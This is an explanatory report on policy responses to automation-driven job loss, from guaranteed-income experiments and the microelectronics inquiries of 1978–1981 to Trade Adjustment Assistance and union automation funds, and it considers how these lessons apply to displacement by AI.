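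For decades, beliefs about how the Winnipeg experiment affected work rested mainly on a single 1991 study, which found almost no reduction. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce that result, and the number of participants did not match the official records. They collected the missing data by hand from the archives, which enlarged the sample of couples by 65 percent, to 821. In the larger sample, hours worked fell by about 26 percent for women and 8 percent for men.

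They also found benefits that the American researchers had hardly looked for. Women with a guarantee were 17 percent more likely than those without one to be satisfied with their marriage, and 27 percent more likely to be satisfied with their husband's help at home. Couples did not separate more often. The answers were collected about two years after the payments began, so they do not show whether the improvement lasted.

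Dauphin had no control group, but researchers have compared it with other places. In 2017 the sociologists David Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that the share of people working or looking for work fell by about 11 percentage points. They attributed roughly 30 percent of this fall to living in a town where many others could also receive payments. The estimate is less reliable than one from a randomized trial, but it suggests that people may work less when their neighbors do, an effect that a trial with scattered families cannot detect.

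Elections can still end an experiment early. Ontario began a basic income trial in 2017 and canceled it the next year, after a new government took office.

### Trials since 2017

Supporters of newer trials often use the term basic income, which strictly means a regular payment to everyone that does not shrink as their earnings rise. But most trials pay a selected group for a year or two. Widerquist (2018) warned in *The Devil's in the Caveats* that citizens and policymakers often expect too much from such research. According to one headline he cited, the world would learn in 2017 whether basic income "makes sense".

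That year Finland began a two-year trial with 2,000 unemployed people, many of them jobless for a long time. They received €560 a month, about the same as the basic unemployment benefit after tax, and kept it if they found a job. The trial gave most of them little extra money while they were unemployed but a much stronger reason to take work. In the first year, participants were no more likely to work than similar people on ordinary benefits.

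In a later twelve-month period, the participants worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group. The government changed the rules for other unemployed people partway through that period, so researchers could not attribute the whole difference to the payments. In a survey that fewer than a third of them answered, participants also reported better well-being and more confidence in their future. The results suggest that money was not the main thing keeping most of these people out of work.

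The largest recent American trial of how cash affects work tested the opposite change by giving people more money without altering what they gained from an extra hour of work. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied 1,000 people in two states who received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 who received $50 a month. OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory, led the project. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their households' income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40 percent.

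In the 2025 revision of their paper, the researchers reported that people who received $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the control group to be working or looking for work. They and their partners each worked one to two hours a week less. Excluding the payments, recipients' individual incomes were about $1,800 a year lower. For each dollar paid out, the household's other income fell by about 29 cents.

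Participants spent most of the extra time on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out even small improvements in job quality. Well-being rose in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. OpenResearch later reported a more lasting kind of benefit. In July 2025, it announced that parents had spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

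These payments did not shrink as people earned more, so the results show only the income effect. A negative income tax of the same size would add the substitution effect and probably reduce work further.

By contrast, the Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) argues that cash strengthens employment. The advocacy group reviewed more than 40 American programs and bases its argument partly on the finding that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of those it compared. Its review combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. A rise over time can mislead, because many people earn more as they get older or as the economy improves. In the OpenResearch trial, incomes rose in both the treatment and control groups, and only comparing the two showed that the payments had slowed the rise.

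The size of the payment also matters. Vivalt and colleagues point to two programs that had no detectable effect on employment. One, in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for nine months, and the other gives low-income mothers $333 a month for six years. These payments may be too small to change how much people work.

Two other local programs show how varied these trials are:

- Cook County, Illinois, paid $500 a month to 3,250 families for two years, ending in January 2025. The money came from a federal pandemic relief law, so the county had no permanent source of funding when the trial began.
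- Ann Arbor, Michigan, paid $528 a month for two years to 100 people with low incomes who worked for themselves, including gig workers. The University of Michigan's *What a guaranteed income pilot reveals about gig workers in Ann Arbor* reports that they spent it mostly on necessities and felt better about their lives and work, but that their access to food and housing had not measurably improved.

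Interest in AI has given these programs a new purpose. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) discusses San Francisco Bay Area programs that paid about $1,300 a month for a year. A reporter who followed some recipients said they spent the money on "little things" that made a great difference to them but would not appear in economic data.

*The first basic income for workers impacted by AI*, from BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters, describes the AI Dividend, a program specifically for workers harmed by AI that began in 2026. Two nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, pay $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. They planned to start with 25 to 50 people and had $300,000, enough to pay exactly 25 people before any other costs. BIEN notes that the program does not meet the network's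 definition of basic income.

The AI Dividend can help its recipients, but it has too few of them to show how cash affects employment. Suppose half the recipients would find work within a year without the payments. In a group of 50, chance alone could easily move that share up or down by 14 percentage points. The effect in the OpenResearch trial was 3.9 points, which is too small to detect in a group of this size.

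The heads of two AI companies differ on such payments. According to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported basic income as a remedy for the damage AI might do, and has funded at least one experiment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called basic income "better than nothing" but would prefer a society in which everyone can contribute.

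### What small, temporary trials cannot show

People who know that payments will end may act differently from people who expect them to continue. Some will keep a job they would otherwise leave, because they will need it later. Others may take time off while the payments make up for some of their lost wages. GAO pointed out that these reactions push the results in opposite directions. In early figures from Seattle and Denver, families enrolled for five or twenty years reduced their work somewhat more than those enrolled for three, so short trials probably underestimate how much a permanent program would reduce work.

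Mass displacement would also change the labor market that recipients face. In a small trial, someone who wants a job can look for one in an ordinary economy, and the main question is whether cash makes people less willing to work. If machines had taken most of the available jobs, people might be willing to work and still find nothing. At the 1986 conference, the economist Robert Solow argued that when unemployment is already high, persuading recipients to look for work would probably not increase the number of people employed.

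Employers might also respond to a national program. If millions of people wanted shorter hours, companies might offer more part-time jobs, or raise pay to attract full-time workers. An experiment with a few hundred families in a large city is too small to cause either change, or to affect rents, prices or aggregate demand. Yet keeping up demand was one of the main reasons the Triple Revolution committee had wanted a guaranteed income.

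Cash trials also do not test how to fund a permanent guarantee. Governments and donors pay for the trials from outside, so the participants and their neighbors do not face a new tax. Under the $3,000 guarantee in the earlier example, a family that loses an $8,000 job would start receiving $3,000. If 10 million such families lost their jobs, the program would cost an extra $30 billion a year, while the government lost the taxes they used to pay. The formula would deliver the money automatically only if the government could still raise it. Some current proposals would draw on the profits of AI companies, but no cash trial has tested whether that would work.

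Most trials also leave out many of the people AI might displace. The New Jersey researchers excluded families with incomes above 150 percent of the poverty line, and the OpenResearch trial excluded those above 300 percent. A payment of $12,000 a year is large for a household that lives on $29,900, but it replaces only 15 percent of the income of an office worker who has lost an $80,000 salary. The trials give little evidence about how such a worker would pay a mortgage or whether they could bear a permanent drop in income.

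Two of the American experiments took place during mass layoffs. Boeing was cutting jobs in Seattle. In Gary, a city of about 175,000 people, newspapers expected the steel industry to lay off 25,000 workers in 1971. Of the four experiments, these two came closest to the conditions of mass displacement. But the layoffs began while researchers were still enrolling families, and families with a guarantee were enrolled at different times from those without one. Riddell and Riddell think this may be why the two groups differed before the payments began, and they judged the results for two-parent families in both cities too unreliable to use.

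## Microelectronics inquiries in Britain, France and Australia, 1978–1981

While the last American income experiments were running, the fear of automation returned in other countries because of the microprocessor, a computer's central circuits on a single silicon chip. A chip that cost less than £5 could do the work of a giant computer from a few years earlier, according to the BBC's *Now the Chips are Down* (1978). In the 1960s automation had mostly meant equipment that only large organizations could afford, but a cheap chip could go into a typewriter, a cash register or a telephone exchange. Typists, bank clerks and telephone technicians now worried about their jobs, as factory workers already did.

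Unemployment was also already high. *Unions and the challenge of technology*, an Australian booklet of about 1980 from the Trade Union Information and Research Centre, put the average rate in the rich countries of the OECD at 5.2 percent, up from about 3 percent in 1973.

### The BBC film and the British inquiries

On March 31, 1978, the BBC broadcast "Now the Chips Are Down", an episode of its science series *Horizon*. The episode showed a machine that read aloud, a driverless tractor and a warehouse without staff. In its summary, the BBC predicted the loss of millions of jobs and asked whether the country had to accept it. After the episode, it held a live debate with a technology researcher, the technical director of the electronics company GEC, and Barrie Sherman, research director of a white-collar union.

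Politicians took up the subject within weeks. In May a member of Parliament asked the employment secretary how the government would adapt to microprocessors that eliminated jobs. In June the prime minister, James Callaghan, told the Central Policy Review Staff, a think tank inside the Cabinet Office, to coordinate work on the social and employment effects. The Department of Employment set up its own study group in July, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament.

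The film did not start the official work, although the dates fit and a timeline by TPEA, an association for technology in education, credits it with having "set a ball rolling in government". Replying to the question in May, the employment minister John Golding referred to "present studies" of the effects on jobs, according to Hansard (1978). The film probably made these studies more urgent and drew more public attention to them.

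The Central Policy Review Staff reported before the end of the year. It rejected forecasts of 3 to 5 million unemployed on the grounds that they underestimated the new markets the technology would create, as Harman recounts in a 1979 socialist pamphlet. Its main advice was that British industry should adopt the chip quickly, since foreign competitors would do so anyway.

The Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development, a panel of scientists and industrialists, gave the employment question to a working party under Sir James Menter. The group was still months from finishing in December 1978, according to Hansard (1978). The council published its report in 1980, after Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had replaced Callaghan's government. The council likewise concluded that Britain risked more jobs by falling behind than by adopting new technology.

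Callaghan's government responded mainly by funding the technology. By December 1978 it had committed more than £400 million, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in Harman's *Is a Machine After Your Job?* Harman complained that ministers had done nothing to protect workers from the technology's effects. This was a fair criticism of the new spending, but Britain already had redundancy payments and an earnings-related supplement to unemployment benefit, both introduced in the 1960s.

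The Conservatives worried even less about jobs. A 1979 party pamphlet, excerpted in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips*, called the threat to employment a "non-problem" and said the real difficulty was moving people from one job to another. That July, the employment minister Jim Lester told Parliament that British industry would adapt better than its competitors "by using its initiative" (Hansard, 1979).

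### How much of Britain's unemployment was technological?

British unemployment was about 1.4 million when the BBC showed the film, and it passed three million in January 1982. That total was close to what the pessimists had predicted, but most economists attribute the rise to causes other than microelectronics.

British manufacturing output fell by roughly 15 percent between 1979 and 1981, as high interest rates and a strong pound hurt exporters. Factories closed or cut production because they could not sell their goods. If machines had simply replaced workers, factories would have produced as much with fewer people.

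Two estimates from the 1980s support this view. The economists Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell attributed most of the rise in male unemployment between the late 1970s and the early 1980s to weak demand. They did not measure the effect of new machines separately, but they found that the movement of jobs out of industry explained little of the rise. The Policy Studies Institute, a research organization, surveyed factories and estimated that microelectronics had eliminated about 34,000 manufacturing jobs from 1981 to 1983, about a twentieth of all the manufacturing jobs lost in those years.

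The factory survey misses office jobs, as well as jobs in British factories that closed because foreign rivals had automated first. Neither study can therefore give technology's exact share of the three million, but both suggest that it was small. Unemployment also fell to about 1.6 million by 1990, while computers were spreading through British offices. The government changed how it counted unemployment several times, which exaggerates the fall, but the fall was still large.

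### The Nora–Minc report in France

In December 1976 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing asked Simon Nora, a senior finance official, how France should manage the spread of computers through society. Nora and his colleague Alain Minc delivered their report in January 1978, and it became a bestseller. They called the combination of computers and telecommunications "telematics".

Nora and Minc were more pessimistic about jobs than the British advisers. Service industries had taken in many of the people who left farms and factories, but they expected computers to stop service employment from growing. They thought banks and insurers might be able to do without 30 percent of their staff within ten years. They still wanted France to computerize quickly. They argued that more competitive industries would earn the foreign currency the country needed to grow, and that this growth could pay for jobs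 elsewhere, including in public and community services.

Their recommendations were mostly about national independence. They wanted the state to direct the telecommunications network, develop French databases, and limit the power of the American company IBM. They proposed no specific program for the bank clerks whose jobs they expected to disappear.

The government adopted many of the report's industrial proposals. It announced a program to promote computing late in 1978, created a computing agency the next year, and developed the home terminal later known as Minitel, which telecommunications engineers had begun planning before the report. The Socialists who took power in 1981 spent more on electronics and nationalized several of the largest companies. To reduce unemployment, they also shortened the working week from 40 to 39 hours and lowered the retirement age to 60, as they had promised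 in the election. Nora and Minc had not proposed either measure.

### The Myers Committee in Australia

Australia's inquiry followed a labor dispute in 1978, when technicians at Telecom, the public telephone company, resisted equipment that would replace some of them. On December 1 that year, Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser announced a committee to recommend how Australia could get the most benefit and least harm from technological change.

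The Australian committee had only three members, named in *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Technological Change in Australia* (Fraser, 1980). The chairman, Rupert Myers, ran the University of New South Wales, and A. G. Coogan became chairman of the mining company Nabalco. The third, W. C. Mansfield, was federal secretary of the union representing Telecom technicians. Their report, *Technological change in Australia* (Myers, 1980), filled four volumes and appeared on July 31, 1980.

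The committee found "no convincing evidence" that change would be so fast or extensive that large groups could not adjust and would stay unemployed. Fraser (1980) quoted this finding in *Electorate Talk* to calm public fears. Like the American commission of 1966, the committee expected people to spend the gains from new technology and so create jobs elsewhere.

The finding was less reassuring than ministers made it sound. The committee conceded that jobs would disappear and said the question was how many and what kind, according to NZPA's *Technology urged on Australia*, a 1980 news agency story. It did not estimate the number, because experts had told it that nobody could do so accurately. So although it found no good evidence for lasting mass unemployment, it had not shown that displacement would be small.

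### Income support for dismissed workers

The committee's most ambitious proposal for workers had two parts, set out in the Australian parliamentary record, Hansard (1980).

1. **Employers' duties.** Employers would have to give notice, help people look for work, and compensate them for lost seniority and similar benefits. The government would ask the Conciliation and Arbitration Commission, a tribunal that set binding pay and conditions, to write these duties into its rulings, known as awards.
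2. **Temporary income support.** The government would add to the unemployment benefits of people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own. They would receive 60 to 75 percent of their former pay, up to a limit, for between one and six months. Both the percentage and the period could rise with years of service.

Someone who had earned $200 a week for ten years with the same employer might receive $150 a week for six months. Someone with three years of service might receive $120 a week for one month, and someone with two years would get no extra support. As with a negative income tax, workers would not have to prove that a machine had replaced them.

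Fraser's industry minister, Phillip Lynch, replied to the report on September 18, 1980 (Australian House of Representatives, *Votes and Proceedings*, 1980), a month before a general election. The government answered the recommendations one by one.

| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Binding rules on notice and consultation | No test case; a council of government, employers and unions would update voluntary guidelines |
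| Temporary income support | No decision until talks with employers and unions |
| Easier mergers between unions | Mostly accepted |
| A bureau to improve working conditions | More research, but inside the existing department |
| A program to inform the public about technology | Accepted |
| Grants of up to $2,000 for small firms to hire computer advisers | Refused |
| More support for industrial research | Largest yearly project grant raised from $500,000 to $750,000 |

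Lynch also offered help that the committee had not requested. The maximum refund for moving costs would rise from $750 to $1,250, and employers could get training subsidies for people still working out their notice.

### Objections to the Myers report

Lynch gave two reasons for hesitating over the income support. Australia paid benefits according to need, and under the scheme some unemployed people would receive more than others who were worse off. Larger redundancy payments by employers would also raise labor costs at a time of inflation and unemployment. The first objection rests on a real conflict of principle, because any benefit based on former earnings pays the most to people who earned the most. The second applies to the employers' payments but not to the government-funded support.

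Cassing and Hillman (1981), in *A Social Safety Net for the Impact of Technical Change*, thought the scheme compensated too few of the losers, because it gave nothing to owners whose equipment was made obsolete by new technology. They also argued that making firms bear some of the cost of dismissals would slow the adjustment that the committee wanted to encourage. This second argument is more persuasive, but the committee was betting that workers who felt secure would resist new machines less, and nobody measured which effect was larger.

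The Labor opposition considered the scheme too small. Its deputy leader, Lionel Bowen, pointed out that the three-year minimum would exclude most young workers. He called the deferral a rejection. He also said existing training programs were a poor substitute because they would reach fewer than 5 in 100 registered unemployed people that year, compared with 11 in 1978.

Bowen also attacked the committee's methods. He said that it had invited mainly employers to its public meetings, and that it had given one consultant, hired on a Wednesday, until the following Monday to report. He also said that it had commissioned more than twenty reports from consultants and drafted its own before some of them were finished. These are an opponent's charges, but if they are correct, the evidence behind the main finding was weaker than it appears in the four volumes.

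Barry Jones, a Labor member who later became science minister, made the most detailed criticism. He noted that barely a page and a half of about 1,500 pages dealt with the historical argument that technology creates jobs in the long term. The committee had not said how long the long term was, or why the future should resemble the past. Jones was right that the length of the delay matters to anyone planning benefits. He was less convincing when he attributed most of the new jobs in history to population growth, because a growing population adds workers as well as customers.

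Some union leaders feared that the report would persuade their members to accept job losses. According to the Trade Union Information and Research Centre, Laurie Carmichael of the metalworkers' union objected that the committee offered redundancy terms but no policy for full employment or a shorter working week. Carmichael also said it had wrongly separated technological change from plant closures, since companies put new machines in the plants they mean to keep and shut the others. Lynch had cited the committee's finding that only about 7 percent of firms dismissed workers because of technology, a figure that was too low if it left out such closures.

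### Elections, spending cuts and the reports' own gaps

Fraser deferred the Myers income support in September 1980 and won the October election, so a change of government cannot explain why it stalled. After the election, he made it harder to revive. His new ministry had fewer departments and strict staff limits, according to PM Transcripts, the official archive of prime ministers' statements. He abolished the Department of Productivity, which was to have run the public information program and the work on working conditions, and moved its functions elsewhere. In 1981 his government announced further cuts of about $560 million and up to 17,000 public service jobs, as NZPA's *Fraser axes 17,000 Public Service jobs* reported. A new benefit had little chance in that budget, but the government had declined to commit to one before the cuts.

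The change of government in 1983 helped. Labor won after a recession had pushed unemployment to about 10 percent, and the national union federation brought the test case that Fraser had refused to sponsor. In 1984 the arbitration commission set standard rules on consultation, notice and severance pay. Severance pay was four weeks' wages after one year of service, rising to eight weeks after four years, according to a 2004 ruling by the commission's successor, the Australian Industrial Relations Commission. Employers with fewer than 15 workers did not have to pay it.

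The first part of the Myers scheme took effect within four years, by the route the committee had proposed, but the second part never did. The severance pay mainly compensated workers for lost benefits and hardship, and Australia's unemployment benefits still did not depend on former earnings.

In Britain the Conservatives kept much of the support for microelectronics but cut some of it, reducing a planned program for computers in schools from £12.5 million to £9 million. Spending limits did more damage to the existing protection for workers. The government stopped paying the earnings-related supplement on new claims in January 1982, the month that unemployment passed three million. Thatcher closed the Central Policy Review Staff in 1983. The official British reports had not contained a plan for displaced workers, so there was none for the election or the cuts to destroy. Nora and Minc's report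 had no such plan either, and its industrial program survived the French change of government in 1981.

### The five questions

| Question | British reports | Nora–Minc | Myers income support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Government departments and industry | The state, especially its telecommunications authority | The federal government, through the benefits system |
| Legal authority? | Existing powers to subsidize industry | The state's telephone monopoly | A change to benefits law |
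| Money? | Large sums for technology, none set aside for displaced workers | Public investment in computing, none set aside for displaced workers | Public funds, with a formula for each worker but no total |
| Date or signal? | None | None for job losses | Dismissal after at least three years with one employer |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Nobody named | A proposed committee would study technology, but nobody would check the scheme |

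The Myers scheme comes closest to a plan, because it had a clear signal and a formula for the payments. The employers' duties were even easier to carry out, because a tribunal could impose them without a new law.

The American commission had no such tribunal. It also reported during a boom, when its subject seemed less urgent, while the British, French and Australian inquiries took place in weak economies that depended heavily on trade. Their reports expressed concern that competitors would automate first, and governments spent the new money on catching up. None of these inquiries proposed anything as large as the American commission's public jobs program or its income floor for all poor families. By October 1981 so many governments had studied the subject that the OECD discussed a review of the national commissions' reports at a meeting in Paris. The economist Paul David describes this discussion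 in *Microelectronics and the Macroeconomic Outlook*.

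## Retraining laws, trade adjustment aid and union automation funds

Most of the inquiries described so far produced advice. In the same years, Congress created two programs for workers who lost their jobs to economic change, and employers in two industries signed contracts with unions to share the costs of new machinery. These programs had money and administrators, but several still failed to reach most of the people they were meant for.

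### The retraining act of 1962

On May 25, 1961, Kennedy told Congress that large-scale unemployment was bad enough in a recession but "would be intolerable" in a period of prosperity. Four days later he sent Congress a bill to retrain workers displaced by automation, and on March 15, 1962, he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act. Kremen, in *MDTA*, a history on the Labor Department's website, writes that the country hailed the Act as the first major law of its kind since the Employment Act of 1946.

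*Public Law 87-415* (1962) paid for courses and gave trainees a weekly allowance for up to a year. The allowance was about equal to the average unemployment benefit in the trainee's state, and at first it went mainly to unemployed heads of families with at least three years of work experience. Trainees did not have to prove that a machine had taken their job. The act also required the secretary of labor to spread information about preventing and relieving the "undesirable manpower effects" of automation.

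As the economy recovered, experienced workers found jobs without the program's help, and those who remained unemployed tended to be young, Black or poorly educated. In November 1963, only twenty months after the signing, the Labor Department began a series of evaluation reports with *Training disadvantaged groups under Manpower development and training act* (Hepler, Goldstein and Dorman, 1963). Congress relaxed the entry rules that December and again in 1965, and in 1966 the department set a goal of filling about two-thirds of the places with disadvantaged people. This was a sensible use of the money, since employers hired these people last, but the law written for workers displaced by automation now mostly served others. About two million people had enrolled by the end of 1973, when Congress replaced the act.

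In the best-known evaluation, published in 1978, the economist Orley Ashenfelter followed the earnings of people trained in 1964. Men gained $150 to $500 a year just after training, but perhaps half that five years later. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, with no sign of decline.

These estimates are uncertain because people usually enter training after a bad year. Their earnings would have partly recovered anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of training. Hyman (2018) notes in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* that economists later found such estimates changed with the choice of comparison group. The act probably raised earnings modestly. But the averages mix displaced workers with people who had never held a steady job, so they do not show how much the act helped the displaced workers Kennedy had in mind.

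### Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962–2022

Trade Adjustment Assistance gave extra income and retraining to workers who lost their jobs to imports. David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, proposed such a program in 1954 to a commission on foreign economic policy, which rejected it 16 to 1. Kennedy introduced a similar bill as a senator, and as president he included the program in the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which also gave him the power to cut tariffs. Jacob Leibenluft, who worked on the federal budget in the Biden administration, covers this history and its implications for AI in Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

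The benefits were generous on paper. Together with unemployment insurance, they could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's former wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training. But to receive them, workers had to establish a chain of causes:

1. The United States had lowered a tariff under a trade agreement.
2. The lower tariff was the major cause of a rise in imports.
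3. Those imports were the major cause of the layoff.

If a shirt factory closed because foreign shirts were cheaper, its workers got no trade adjustment aid if the tariff on shirts had not changed, or if low foreign wages had done more than the tariff cut to increase imports. The government rejected all 26 petitions that workers and their unions filed in the program's first six years, and approved the first one in November 1969. Equitable Growth blames wording that Congress had tightened during negotiations, the Tariff Commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the White House.

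Congress removed the link to tariffs in the Trade Act of 1974. It was now enough that imports had "contributed importantly" to the job loss, and the Labor Department had to decide each case within 60 days. In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bayard calls this change an important factor in the act's passage. The department approved about 1.3 million workers for aid between 1975 and 1981.

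The new test was easier to meet but still hard to apply. GAO's *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977) found that the criteria were vague, officials interpreted the law inconsistently, and most nonunion workers did not know the program existed. GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974 to New England* (1978) reported that payments there usually arrived late and that workers rarely used the employment services. Over the program's first 25 years, more than 97 percent of the $4.5 billion spent on workers went to income payments, which left little for training or moving costs.

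In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a critical article published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Dorn argued that workers had used the aid mainly to get through temporary layoffs in heavily unionized industries. The government approved aid for nearly 700,000 workers in 1980 alone. President Reagan then persuaded Congress to cut the payments, and his administration judged claims more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982.

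Trade Adjustment Assistance depended on trade bills for its survival. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and Its Role in U.S. Trade Policy* (2011), the Congressional Research Service observed that Congress gave the program long extensions and more money when it was part of major trade legislation, as in 1962, 1974 and 2002, and that the program struggled when Congress considered it separately. In 2009 Congress opened it to service workers for the first time. By the 2020s the bargain of lower tariffs in exchange for help to workers no longer held, and Congress let the program lapse in 2022. It now serves only people approved before then.

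### Did the aid help those who received it?

Two large studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Labor Department commissioned the first from the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet 2012) summarizes its results. The researchers compared participants with unemployed people outside the program who had similar ages, schooling, work histories and local labor markets.

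The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators mainly according to how busy they were, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Hyman compared such groups to estimate the effect of the aid, much as a randomized trial would.

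| | D'Amico and Schochet | Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 4 years | 10 years |
| Effect on earnings | Between $3,300 lower and no different in the fourth year | About $50,000 higher in total over ten years |
| Value compared with cost | A loss to society of $53,802 per participant | A yearly return of 0 to 9.1 percent |

Participants in the first study spent an average of 80 weeks in the program and earned little during that time. When they returned to work, they started at lower pay than the comparison group. Of those who had trained for an occupation and were employed in the fourth year, only 37 percent worked in that occupation. But about half of the trainees finished after the 2007–09 recession had begun, while many people in the comparison group had found jobs before it. D'Amico and Schochet acknowledged this problem and warned that four years might be too short to measure the full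 benefits.

In Hyman's study, workers gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained and then earned more than similar workers whose petitions were denied. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and most of the rest came from working more. The yearly gain shrank and had disappeared by the tenth year.

Hyman's result is the more convincing of the two, because matching cannot remove differences that researchers do not observe, and he followed people for much longer. But it applies more narrowly than the headline figure suggests. He left out anyone who had earned $50,000 or more in a year, and most of the workers came from stand-alone manufacturing plants, so the results provide little evidence about workers such as displaced accountants.

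Another part of the program did well. From 2002, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. According to Equitable Growth, a 2024 study by Hyman and two colleagues compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments covered the cost.

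The program's greater failure was missing so many people. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated that competition from China cost as many as two million American jobs. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The job losses are a total over several years and the program figures are annual, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still large. Only about half of the workers who qualified received any significant help.

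### Why proof would be harder for AI

A trade investigator could look for definite evidence. Under the later rules, a group of workers qualified for aid if imports had reduced their employer's sales, if the employer had moved production abroad, or if the employer supplied or bought from a company affected in either way. Customs records showed what had entered the country, and investigators could compel companies to hand over confidential sales figures.

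Even with this evidence, the outcome depended partly on who handled the case. Hyman found that a group's chance of approval rose by about 6 percentage points if its investigator's general approval rate was 10 points higher. Petitions filed by employers were 22 points more likely to succeed than those filed by state career centers. Employers may have had stronger cases, or better access to the records that investigators wanted.

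Imports appear in customs records, but a company's use of AI does not. A company can add AI to software it already uses, and may then leave vacancies unfilled, in which case there is no dismissed worker to file a petition. A company that uses no AI may also lose customers to one that does. Employers could also have reasons to misstate the cause of layoffs. A manager might prefer to tell investors that AI was the cause rather than falling sales, but would have a reason to hide AI's role if the government charged companies for AI layoffs.

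The number of jobs lost to automation can be ambiguous even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose a call center with 200 employees loses a client that accounts for 20 percent of its calls, and installs software that handles 25 percent of the remaining calls. It then needs 120 people, so 80 lose their jobs.

| Order of calculation | Jobs lost to the client's departure | Jobs lost to the software |
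|---|---|---|
| Client leaves first | 40 | 40 |
| Software arrives first | 30 | 50 |

If the law required AI to account for more than half of the losses, all 80 workers would qualify under the second calculation and none under the first. Neither calculation shows which workers lost their jobs to the software. A looser test, like the one Congress adopted for trade in 1974, would cover all 80 in either case, even those who lost their jobs because the client left.

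One alternative to investigating each employer is to decide eligibility by occupation. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and use it to certify job losses. This would be much faster, but it would admit some people whose jobs had disappeared for reasons other than automation and exclude displaced workers whose occupation was not yet on the list.

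Equitable Growth also favors automatic eligibility for high-risk occupations, but suggests that most aid should go to displaced workers whatever the cause, with extra help for those displaced by AI. Leibenluft argues that it would be perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much better than a low-paid worker dismissed for another reason. Nixon similarly proposed in 1973 to phase out trade assistance and improve unemployment benefits for everyone. The broader approach costs more because it also pays people whom AI did not affect. The extra cost is reasonable if the alternative is a test that officials cannot apply, but Congress would have to accept it openly.

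### The Armour automation fund

Unions and employers could avoid some of these difficulties because they already knew who the workers were and which plants would close. In the summer of 1959, the meatpacker Armour & Company closed plants that had employed about 5,000 people. That September, it agreed with its two main unions to create an automation fund.

Armour paid one cent into the fund for every hundred pounds of meat it shipped, up to a total of $500,000. The contract gave the money to a joint committee of company and union representatives, with an outside chairman, to study displacement and try out remedies for later closures. Split equally, the full $500,000 would have given $100 to each of the 5,000 people who had just lost their jobs.

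The first trial went badly. Armour closed its Oklahoma City plant in 1960, and about 170 of some 400 workers asked to be tested for retraining. The testers recommended retraining for only about 60 of them. Many of the others had little schooling and had spent years in jobs that existed only in meatpacking.

The unions won more in the 1961 contract, which required 90 days' notice of a closure, gave workers the right to transfer to other Armour plants, and provided $65 a week to those waiting for a transfer. Equitable Growth credits the committee with learning from its early struggles and combining moving aid, retraining and government programs. The economists George Shultz and Arnold Weber, who worked with the committee, found that women, older workers and minority workers still had the most trouble finding new jobs.

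Workers accepted that Armour alone would decide which plants to close, but they did not give up any specific work rules for the fund. The fund came too late for those dismissed that summer, and it did nothing for workers at other packing companies.

### The West Coast dock agreement

The dockworkers' union had much more to offer employers. Since the 1930s its members on the West Coast had enforced rules that limited the weight of each sling load, set minimum crew sizes, and required longshoremen to unload and restack cargo that truck drivers had already put on pallets. In October 1960 the union, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers change these rules and bring in machines in exchange for $29 million over five and a half years.

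About $18 million of this was for retirement and similar benefits. A longshoreman with 25 years of service could receive $7,920 on retiring at 65, or leave at 62 and collect the same amount in payments of $220 a month over three years. The other $11 million would guarantee longshoremen at least 35 hours' pay a week if machines reduced the available work. The guarantee did not cover work lost in an ordinary business slump, so, as with trade assistance, someone had to determine what had caused the loss.

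Cargo grew, so the guarantee was never needed and nobody had to resolve that problem. In 1966 the union divided the unused money among its eligible members, who received about $1,200 each. The retirement benefit avoided the problem because it depended on age and service.

The economist Paul Hartman, who studied the agreement, estimated that employers saved several times the size of the fund. Bridges had sold the work rules for a low price, though the members kept their jobs and might have lost the rules anyway.

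The benefits went only to fully registered longshoremen (A men). B men, who had a lower registration and took the work that was left, received nothing from the fund, and neither did casual workers. They were the first to lose hours when crews shrank. A new contract in 1966 dropped the pay guarantee. Shipping containers then reduced the work much faster, and the dockworkers went on strike in 1971. The 1972 settlement restored guaranteed pay, with a smaller amount for B men.

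The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress called collective bargaining an "excellent vehicle" for managing change, but wrote that bargaining had sometimes "failed spectacularly". The commission wanted companies and unions to discuss new technology continuously, rather than in the last exhausting weeks before a contract expired. That approach depends on workers having a union. About a third of private-sector workers belonged to one in the late 1950s, compared with about 6 percent in the mid-2020s, and few of the office workers most exposed to AI are members.

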